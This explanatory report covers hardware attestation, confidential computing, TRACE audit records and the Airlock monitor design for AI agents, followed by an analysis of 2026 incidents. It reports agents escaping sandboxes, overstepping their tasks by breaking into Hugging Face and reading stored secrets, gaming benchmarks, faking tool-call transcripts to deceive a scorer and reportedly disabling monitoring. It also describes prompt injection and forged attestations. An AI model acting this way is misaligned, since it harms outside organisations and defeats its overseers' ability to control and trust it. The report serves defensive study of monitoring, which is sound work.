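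The design mainly addresses distrust between companies. A model's owner can install it in a customer's data centre without letting the customer's administrators copy the weights, and the customer's data stays hidden from whoever runs the hardware. NVIDIA does not claim to protect against several other dangers. The host can still refuse to run the workload or shut it down, applications must secure their own network connections and storage, and verified software may still contain vulnerabilities. A model's tendency to obey text in a document is one such vulnerability, because encrypting the memory around the model does not change how it responds to that text.

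Evidence about two chips must also show that they are in the same machine. Otherwise a dishonest operator could present a genuine report from a GPU in another machine. Researchers demonstrated this in 2025.

### An attested agent that follows a planted instruction

Suppose the attested agent gets the report with the hidden line, which tells it to send a colleague the summary that the employee wanted only for herself. At nine, the verifier attests the machine. The kernel, weights and policy engine match, and the broker releases the keys. At ten, the agent reads the report and obeys the hidden line. The policy engine checks the email against P1, finds an internal recipient and allows it. At eleven, the verifier attests the machine again, and all three still match.

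Attestation worked properly throughout, because the hidden line entered the model's context as data and changed neither the weights nor the policy. Measuring the context as well would not help, because the verifier would need an expected hash for every harmless report the agent might read.

Attestation still lets the organisation detect whether an administrator removed P1 before start-up or substituted a tampered model, because either change would alter the measurements. But if someone planted a backdoor before the organisation approved the weights, the expected hash is that of the backdoored weights, and attestation will confirm that the machine loaded them.

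| Question | What a valid attestation shows |
|---|---|
| Which weights did the machine load? | The approved ones, if the measurement covers them. They may contain a backdoor. |
| Which policy did the machine load? | The approved one, if the measurement covers it. Its definition of external email may omit calendar invitations. |
| Is the software still intact? | A launch measurement cannot settle this. |
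| Why did the agent send the email? | Nothing. |

The third row matters most for an agent that runs for weeks. If an attacker exploits a kernel bug at 10:30, the launch measurement stays the same, so the 11:00 attestation still passes. According to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, launch-time attestation has become a foundation of confidential computing, but continuous attestation of a running system remains largely undefined. A working group at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published the framework as a draft for public review in July 2026.

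The draft, MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), separates evidence about the platform, the software image and the running system, which includes the kernel and the processes above it. It treats GPU attestation as guidance, not as a requirement. Evidence about the running system could reveal altered code in a running kernel, but the agent that obeyed the hidden line was running unaltered code.

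### TRACE: a record to show an auditor

An attestation gives evidence to one verifier at one moment. A company that has to show a regulator in December how its agent ran in June needs a record it can store. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) specifies such a record. The software's PyPI download page, *TRACE v0.1*, gives an example for an agent that processes payments.

| Part of the record | Contents |
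|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's name and the time of issue |
| Model | Provider, model name, version and a hash of the weights |
| Runtime | The type of trusted hardware and the measurement |
| Policy | A hash of the policy files, their version and whether the monitor enforces them |
| Data | A label, here "confidential" |
| Tools | A hash of the transcript of tool calls and the number of calls |
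| Build | Where the software came from |
| Appraisal | The verifier's name and its verdict |
| Registry and key | A link to a public append-only registry and a public key |

Most of this comes from existing standards. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), one standard supplies the format of the signed record, another defines who produces the evidence and who checks it, and a third, still in draft, covers the public registry. Version 0.1 supports confidential virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors and Nvidia's H100 GPU.

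For the employee's summary, a TRACE record would show the approved model, the approved policy, enforcement switched on and a hash of the tool calls. An auditor who obtained the transcript could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it, and would see the email to the colleague. The auditor can't learn anything about the calls from the hash alone, and so depends on the operator to keep the transcript. Even with the transcript, the auditor couldn't tell whether the employee had asked for that email.

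The project's reference implementation enforces policy at the tool-call boundary, so it could miss a network connection that the agent's own script opens. The agent's hardware also cannot measure the model's weights if an outside provider hosts them. The operator would have to trust the hash the provider reports or obtain an attestation from the provider's servers too.

Signing a record also preserves any mistakes in it. The example's issue time is in June 2025, but later dates appear in its registry link (June 2026) and its model version (October 2025). This is harmless in an illustration, but an auditor who found it in a real record would have to work out which date was wrong.

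The record supports the claim that attested software logged particular calls under a particular policy. It does not establish that each call had only the effects it requested, a condition that Zhang and Zhang had to assume. Aaron Fulkerson, chief executive of OPAQUE, the company that leads the project, makes the broader claim that organisations can "prove what they actually did", meaning their models and agents (OPAQUE, 2026).

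The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August 2026 that it had accepted the TRACE specification and would provide neutral governance. It says AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute developed TRACE with OPAQUE. The backers stand to gain from its adoption. AMD and Intel sell processors with the necessary hardware, and Microsoft rents out confidential virtual machines. OPAQUE sells a platform, OPAQUE 3.0, advertised as providing independently verifiable evidence of what agents did (Enterprise AI World, *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0 Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity*). These commercial interests don't count against the design, but neither the foundation's announcement nor OPAQUE's describes an independent test of it.

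TRACE is also young; in June 2026, its developers labelled it a draft and a developer preview, and warned of incompatible changes before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated software builds can download a package many times, so the figure is a poor measure of how many organisations use it. The first announcements named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine published a correction after learning that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

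### Giving the monitor its own virtual machine

A confidential virtual machine protects its contents from the host, but it does not protect the programs inside it from one another. If the agent and its monitor share a machine, an agent that takes over the kernel can rewrite the monitor's policy, read its passwords and stop its logging. The launch measurement will not change, so an outside verifier may not notice.

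Airlock, a design that researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft published in November 2026, puts the agent and its monitor in separate confidential virtual machines. The workload machine holds the agent, its tools and any agents it starts. The Airlock machine holds the monitor, the passwords and the log. Abdollahi and colleagues were responding to incidents in which agents had broken out of their sandboxes. They assume that the attacker may control the agent from the start, take over the workload machine's kernel and have the host's help.

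| Where the monitor runs | If the agent takes over its own kernel | If the host is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary software on the host | The monitor survives if the agent can't break out to the host | The monitor falls |
| In the agent's confidential virtual machine | The monitor falls | The host can't read or alter the monitor |
| In its own confidential virtual machine | The monitor survives | The host can't read or alter the monitor |

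For the last arrangement to work, the agent must have no way around the monitor. The workload machine can reach the network and files only through two devices, one for each, and the Airlock machine serves both. Each machine carries a policy that identifies the other by its launch measurement. Arm's firmware, which the researchers extended, checks that the two policies agree. It then gives both machines a block of shared memory that nothing else can access, and removes any memory that the workload shared with the host.

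Neither machine can change its policy afterwards, and the Airlock machine's attestation token includes a measurement of the policy. A verifier can therefore confirm which monitor is running and that the agent's machine is paired only with this monitor. This is relevant to a weakness in Rhodes and Kang's proof, which includes the probability that effects escape the record but gives no value for it. Airlock cannot supply that value, but it gives an outsider hardware-backed evidence that one machine's ordinary file and network traffic must pass through the monitor.

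The drawback is that the trusted computing base includes more than firmware. It consists of the processor, the firmware with its new code, and everything in the Airlock machine: a Linux kernel, the monitor, two policy engines, the device software and the logging service. All of these components have to handle malicious requests from the workload correctly. The proofs about an early version of Arm's firmware do not cover the 629 lines that Airlock adds to the firmware.

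### One email and one file

Suppose the agent sends its summary through a web-based mail service. The prototype uses OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running and restricting agents. OpenShell places a small program called a broker beside the agent.

The agent tries to open a connection to the mail service. The broker intercepts the attempt and forwards it through shared memory to the monitor in the Airlock machine. The monitor checks the destination and the type of web request against a list the user supplied. If the list permits the request, the logging service writes a record of the connection to Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only store that Microsoft runs elsewhere. The monitor opens the connection from the Airlock machine's own network card only after the ledger confirms the entry.

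The agent holds only a fake password for the mail service, which the monitor replaces with the real one in requests to approved destinations. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that an approved destination could still leak the real password by repeating it in a reply.

If the agent has taken over the broker, it can forge requests, but it can still reach only the permitted destinations. The monitor treats everything from the workload machine as an untrusted request and checks it against the same list.

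A file request takes a similar route. When the agent opens the report, the workload's kernel sends a request through shared memory, and a policy engine in the Airlock machine compares the path with its rules. The Airlock machine then opens the file itself and returns the contents. It does not follow links that lead outside the directory set aside for the workload.

File rules are harder to enforce than network rules once the kernel is hostile. The engine applies different rules to different users of the workload machine, but it relies on that machine's kernel to identify the user. A hostile kernel could label the agent's request as coming from the administrator account, and the engine would then apply that account's rules. A compromised agent could therefore read anything that any account on the workload machine may read. If the agent must never open D, the organisation should keep D out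 of the shared directory.

Airlock's lists of destinations and paths also cannot express P1, which depends on whether a file read came before an email. Both events pass through the Airlock machine, so a developer could run the automaton for P1 there, but it would need to find the recipient inside each request to the mail service. Even then, it would allow the summary that the hidden line caused the agent to send to the colleague. Abdollahi and colleagues make no claim about the intent behind permitted actions, and they exclude misuse of services the agent has permission to use.

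### What survives when a machine falls

| What the attacker controls | What still holds | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The workload machine | The monitor's policy, the real passwords and the log | All data in the workload machine, and free use of permitted destinations |
| The Airlock machine | Log entries already in the outside ledger | The policy, the passwords and all later log entries |
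| The host | The secrecy and integrity of both machines' memory and of the channel between them | The power to delay or stop either machine, and to tamper with unprotected disks |

After compromising the Airlock machine, an attacker can add false entries to the ledger but cannot rewrite old ones. The log sends records to the ledger in windows that last two seconds by default, so the attacker can erase only the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups. New encrypted web connections don't have this gap, because each one waits for the ledger. The log also writes an entry every ten seconds when nothing is happening, so an investigator can distinguish an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

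The Airlock machine shows which software wrote the log entries by including a hash of its ledger key's certificate in its attestation token. The token also identifies the machine's current boot. A forger who copied the token to the start of a false log would have to sign the entries with a different key or name a different boot, and a verifier would detect the mismatch.

The log is less detailed than a transcript of tool calls. It records that the agent connected to the mail service but not what it sent, and a single connection could carry several emails. It also combines all reads and writes of an open file into one record. An investigator could tell from the log that the agent opened the report and then contacted the mail service, but would need the mail service's records to find the recipient.

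The design withholds the user's passwords from the agent, so even if the agent finds a way onto the network that avoids the Airlock machine, it can't send mail from the employee's account. It could still send an outsider whatever it has read.

If the host is also hostile, the agent has other ways to leak information. The workload machine must still contact the host to use some simulated hardware, and an agent working with the host could encode a secret in the values it requests or in the timing of its requests. On current Arm interrupt controllers, the host can also see that one machine is signalling the other. Airlock reduces the number of covert channels but does not establish P2.

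### Speed on a development board

Abdollahi and colleagues could not buy a processor with Arm's confidential computing features when they built Airlock. They checked that the design worked in an emulator, then measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a development board that imitates those features in software because its chip lacks them. The measurements therefore approximate the design's performance overhead. Nobody has yet tested its isolation on the intended hardware, and the case for its security rests on an analysis of the design.

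The two machines have to notify each other whenever a request or reply is ready. Over 50,000 rounds, a notification and its answer took a median of 9.9 microseconds when the firmware delivered them directly and 38.5 microseconds when they went through the host. Direct delivery also made the exchange more private because it kept the host out.

For large amounts of data, throughput between the agent's side and the monitor was 51% to 70% lower than between two programs in one virtual machine. A 64-byte message made the round trip slightly faster than in the single virtual machine (30.9 microseconds against 35.3), but a 256-kilobyte message took more than twice as long. Most file operations lost no more than 14% of their throughput. The exception was a program that saves each small write to disk before continuing, which lost 35%.

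These losses matter less in ordinary use, because an agent spends most of its time waiting for its model to respond. The researchers ran 12 tasks six times each with an agent called OpenClaw.

| Setup | Mean time per task |
|---|---|
| Agent and monitor in one virtual machine | 85.7 seconds |
| Airlock without the outside ledger | 91.4 seconds |
| Airlock with the outside ledger | 95.0 seconds |

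Time spent on local work rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. Part of the increase may come from how the researchers divided the board's resources. The agent's machine had three processor cores and 3 gigabytes of memory when it ran alone, but under Airlock, one core and 1 gigabyte went to the monitor. The ledger added about a quarter of a second to each new encrypted connection, and a task opened about 15. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

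In these runs, the agent called OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet. The planner was therefore outside both virtual machines, and the Airlock machine's attestation did not cover the model's weights. Any part of the report or D that entered the model's context also left the machine for a permitted destination. An organisation that wants evidence about the planner would have to run the model on attested hardware, as in Nvidia's design, or ask the provider for attestation.

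Versions for Intel's and AMD's processors remain future work and would need the manufacturers' cooperation. The design protects data in memory, so stored files need separate protection against a host that replaces the disk with an older copy. Besides the misuse of permitted services, Abdollahi and colleagues exclude denial of service, wrong answers from the agent, flaws in the processor or firmware, and physical attacks.

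### Attackers who can touch the hardware

In 2025, three groups of attacks exploited the gap left by the last exclusion. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM and WireTap targeted machines with DDR4 memory, and that TEE.fail was the first to work against the newer DDR5.

WireTap extracted a signing key from Intel's SGX, which protects single programs, and used it to forge attestations that Intel's software accepted. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that affects SGX and Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, as well as AMD's SEV-SNP on recent Zen 5 processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000.

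An attacker with a key from an Intel machine in good standing can sign any measurements they like, even on a machine with no protection. In the example of the rented server, a dishonest operator could load a policy engine without P1, send the verifier the expected hashes and receive the keys. Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running a workload outside any trusted environment, and presented evidence from a GPU in a different computer as their own.

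Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside their products' security guarantees. Intel cannot fix the memory encryption by updating the processor's internal code, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, and AMD planned no firmware update. The affected hardware will therefore remain vulnerable for as long as it is in use.

A corrupted planner acting remotely can run code, exploit the kernel and forge requests, but it cannot attach equipment to a memory module without an accomplice on site. Large data centres have guards, access controls and cameras to keep such people out. An organisation that worries mainly about its own agent, and trusts the company that houses the server, can therefore still rely on attestation against software attacks.

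Attestation is less reliable when the person who holds the machine has a reason to cheat. Airlock suggests that a booking website could check that a request comes from an agent confined by an attested monitor, and its design is meant for laptops and phones as well as servers. On a laptop, the customer whose agent the website must trust also owns the hardware. Nobody has shown that the 2025 attacks work on Arm's architecture, but Airlock does not claim to protect against an owner with tools and time.

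Ordinary attestation does not show who holds the machine. According to the forum post, a customer of Google's cloud can verify that the machine has a genuine Intel processor and the expected firmware, but the token contains no statement from Google that the machine is in its data centre. Someone could run the published firmware on a machine in their basement and obtain an attestation that looked the same.

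Two remedies are in development. Chuang and colleagues report that some networks now check that a machine is in a known cloud, or accept only particular processors in places they consider secure. Intel has published a scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the company operating a processor signs a statement that it controls that processor, though the tools for it had not shipped when the forum post appeared. Both remedies require trust in a named operator as well as the hardware.

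Having several operators run copies of a monitor helps detect false decisions but doesn't protect secrets. If three operators each run a copy on the same email and one has tampered with its copy, the rulings will differ and an honest operator can raise an alarm. But if all three copies need to read D, any operator can leak it.

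## What incidents in 2026 showed about detection

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published accounts, and outside investigators read the agents' written reasoning, so we can tell who noticed the attack, from which record, and how long after it began. Much less is public about three other cases, but their dates can be compared with those of the July attack.

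| Case | What agents did | Who noticed, and from what | Delay | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security tests | Broke into outside organisations, from April | Anthropic, by 30 July | Up to 4 months | 30 July: the public |
| Australian Medicare portal | Gained access, 18 June | OpenAI, in August | 6 to 11 weeks | 10 September: the government |
| OpenAI's package server, first takeover | Became administrators, 26 June | OpenAI, 5 July, after an outage | 9 days | 6 July: the server's developer |
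| Attack on Hugging Face | Broke in and took data, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July, from security telemetry | 2 days | 16 July: the public |
| OpenAI's part in that attack | Ran the attack, 11 to 13 July | OpenAI, 20 July, from matching credentials | 9 days | 21 July: the public |
| OpenAI's package server, second takeover | Stole its signing key, 13 July | OpenAI, 19 July, from an alert about unusual calls | 6 days | August: the public |
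| OpenAI training run | Reached an outside chatbot, 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September | Up to 5 days | By 25 September: the public |

### An alert that nobody acted on

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training were leaving one another notes on that server by 12 May. By 26 May they had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team observed both the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face.

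On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run made themselves administrators of the server. The next day, a security tool flagged network scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

The agents continued for another week, until their traffic took the server down late on 4 July. Only the investigation of that outage revealed the unauthorised administrator account. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the flaw and resumed its security evaluations on 7 July. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it. Agents reached an outside website again within two days of the rebuild.

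Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. One it failed to act on was the alert of 27 June, which was correct and came within a day. The people who received it worked out much of what was happening. Better detection would have added little, because the failure was in the decision that followed.

### Hugging Face notices first

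The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's systems came at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Once the agents could run code on one of the company's machines, they gained administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the signals from the company's security telemetry, and several of them together exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. It later changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that a signal had waited over the weekend, although the disclosure does not mention such a delay.

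Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the attack in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial models refused the work because the log was full of attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. From the log, Hugging Face could tell what the attacker had done and which credentials it had touched, but not whose agents had carried out the attack. On 16 July it still did not know which model had driven them.

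The data they took hinted at their purpose. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and CyberGym, a similar benchmark. An intruder who wanted money or secrets would probably have taken other data.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

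On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet suspect its own agents.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual calls to the company's identity systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors, and took over the machine that hosted the package server. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to keep the tool from detecting them, but they had the credentials while people were still working out what the alert meant.

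Investigators found the link to Hugging Face a day later, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and that its investigation had also found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server. So OpenAI attributed the attack to its own agents nine days after the first leak and four days after Hugging Face had publicly announced the attack.

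OpenAI had better evidence all along in its transcripts, which contained the plans the agents had written. But the company's monitoring of written reasoning had focused on internal coding work and mostly didn't cover research runs like this one.

### What the written reasoning added

In late July and August, OpenAI let three researchers examine those transcripts, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chains of thought, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never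 meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A log of actions could not have shown whether the agents recognized this, and Fortune (2026) had suggested in late July that the models might not even have considered what they did to be cheating.

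It also revealed a motive that outsiders were unlikely to guess. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as set. OpenAI reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to compute the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, and they went into Hugging Face largely to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

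Even with the agents' reasoning available, the two accounts of why the agents acted differ a little. OpenAI emphasises their search for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues emphasise their interest in the scorer. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier found interest in the scorer in 97, and interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. Most agents had both reasons, though the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely.

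OpenAI claims that the reasoning monitor it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the models wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. But OpenAI made the claim after learning what the behaviour looked like, and gave no false-alarm rate. Such a monitor might also work less well on GPT-6 Astra, which writes down less evidence of its own misbehaviour.

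Paging the security team also does not by itself stop a run, and on 27 June one alert had already reached people who let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, people paged about a severe alert are expected to pause the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers. Because corruption is usually rare, many of these pauses will interrupt legitimate work, and the rule will last only as long as researchers tolerate the interruptions.

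### Accurate logs of false results

Some agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts (96) contained faked tool calls. The agents had altered the software that runs their commands, so a transcript could show one command when a different one had run. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

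The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, and the steps needed to set them up were visible in the transcripts. The investigators could not rule out subtler fakes, and their classifier had missed some cases that they later found by other means.

OpenAI's report seems to contradict this. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The most likely way to reconcile the two accounts is that some entries were false when the system recorded them, but nobody altered any entry afterwards. A hash chain of the kind Tallam tested protects only against later alteration, so it would have preserved "SPOOFTEST" unchanged. To expose a fake, an investigator needs either the agent's reasoning or a second record from somewhere the agent does not control, such as the network gateway. The agents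 hardly tried to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the whole transcript could have read it too, and the investigators do not know why.

These agents put a great deal of work into forging evidence for a scorer they wrongly believed existed. Announcing that a monitor reads tool records may therefore encourage a capable agent to attack those records.

Other gaps in the evidence had ordinary causes. Container resets had wiped parts of many transcripts. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated when they happened and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had twice held administrator access to its server. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but they cannot rule it out.

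There was too much material to read by hand, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively by submitting a malicious code change under a harmless description. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. *AgentCity* raises this concern about checkers that share a model with the agents they check. Hugging Face avoided the problem by using GLM-5.2, though it did so out of necessity.

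At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven classed in the analysis as the attack's most important coordinators. The cause is unknown, but the investigators suspect that an outside process ended them. Hugging Face did not cut off the rest until the next day, so detection was not the main reason the attack lost momentum.

### The other cases

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report attributes the break-ins to misconfigured evaluations. The tests therefore lacked full mediation, because a correctly isolated test cannot reach a real organisation. Review was also slow, at least for the earliest incident, although the disclosure date gives only an upper limit on how long Anthropic took to notice.

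In the Medicare case, an agent accessed a portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme on 18 June. OpenAI knew of the access in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. Timely review was clearly missing, but the dates do not show whether the access bypassed a control or passed through one whose policy allowed it. The government also depended on OpenAI, the agent's developer, for the news and received it at least ten days after OpenAI knew, whereas Hugging Face had detected its intruder itself.

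On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot a question, Press Trust of India reported that month. OpenAI stopped the run and had disclosed the incident by 25 September. Mediation failed, as it had in the July attack, but review was much faster this time.

Abdollahi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report of 23 October, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, as the source for several further escapes from different sandboxes during training. They add in their abstract that follow-up audits found agents disabling monitoring and tampering with logs. If so, some agents went beyond the faked entries in the July transcripts and attacked the monitor itself. But the abstract gives no specific cases or numbers, so it is second-hand evidence that this happened and doesn't show how often it happened or how long it went unnoticed.

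### Which guarantee was missing in July

The July attack involved failures of all four guarantees that a monitor needs, though not equally.

- *Full mediation.* On 9 July, an agent tried to reach the internet directly and OpenAI's network controls refused. It then went through the package server, which those controls did not adequately restrict. This failure did the most damage.
- *A policy covering the action.* To post messages, agents created folders on the server and put the text in the folders' names. They needed only the permissions for installing packages, so a monitor that checked each request against those permissions would have approved every message.
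- *An intact record.* The records were good enough to reconstruct the attack, apart from the faked tool calls and the gaps left by resets.
- *Timely review.* OpenAI had warnings in May, June and early July, and took five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation on 19 July.

Nobody has rerun the attack against a different design, so we can only infer whether formal verification or trusted execution would have helped. Proving that the network controls enforced their rules would probably have changed nothing, since they did refuse the direct connection. The package server was part of the trusted computing base whether or not anyone had listed it there, and a commercial product of that kind is far harder to verify formally than seL4's 10,000 lines of code. OpenAI chose a simpler remedy and removed the server from the research environment.

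Airlock runs its monitor in a separate virtual machine, which would presumably have survived on 9 July, when two agents took over the machines that contained their sandboxes. Airlock might not have kept the agents off the internet, though. If the user's list of permitted destinations had included the package server, the agents could still have used that server to fetch things.

Attestation could have helped more in one episode. From 9 July, agents tried to make the package server distribute their own software under the name of a trusted test program. They planted the software, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. A machine that had loaded it would have failed an attestation check, which requires the machine to prove what it has loaded before it receives its task. An ordinary hash comparison would also have caught the substitution, and it needs no special hardware.

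No proof or processor would have changed the decision of 27 June to let the run continue.

### How far these cases can be trusted as evidence

The table includes only incidents that somebody noticed, which makes detection delays look shorter than they are. An incident from June 2026 that nobody discovers until 2028 is missing from any list made now. The longest delay in the table is about four months, but no incident from spring 2026 could have shown a delay of more than several months by the end of the year. An agent that erased its traces might never appear in the table.

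Most of the facts also come from the companies whose agents were responsible. The July attack is the best checked, because Hugging Face had its own log and no reason to protect OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues provide a further check on the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their review did not cover the warnings in May, the takeover on 19 July or the quality of OpenAI's response. They say that the report marks every redaction important to their conclusions, and that they had future cooperation from AI companies in mind when they negotiated the text.

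According to The Decoder, METR had called in July for independent investigators to examine whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had produced the behaviour. METR expected such an inquiry to take weeks or months. The investigation at OpenAI was limited to six days and excluded both questions.

Finally, the count of incidents in 2026 cannot be turned into a rate, because nobody has published how many agent runs took place that year. The July evaluation comes closest to providing a rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and if that means at least 20,000, the 1,200 that used the message board were at most 6% of them. But those agents had their safety filters switched off, and many had impossible tasks and days to spend on them, so the figure is weak evidence about an agent that summarises reports in an office.
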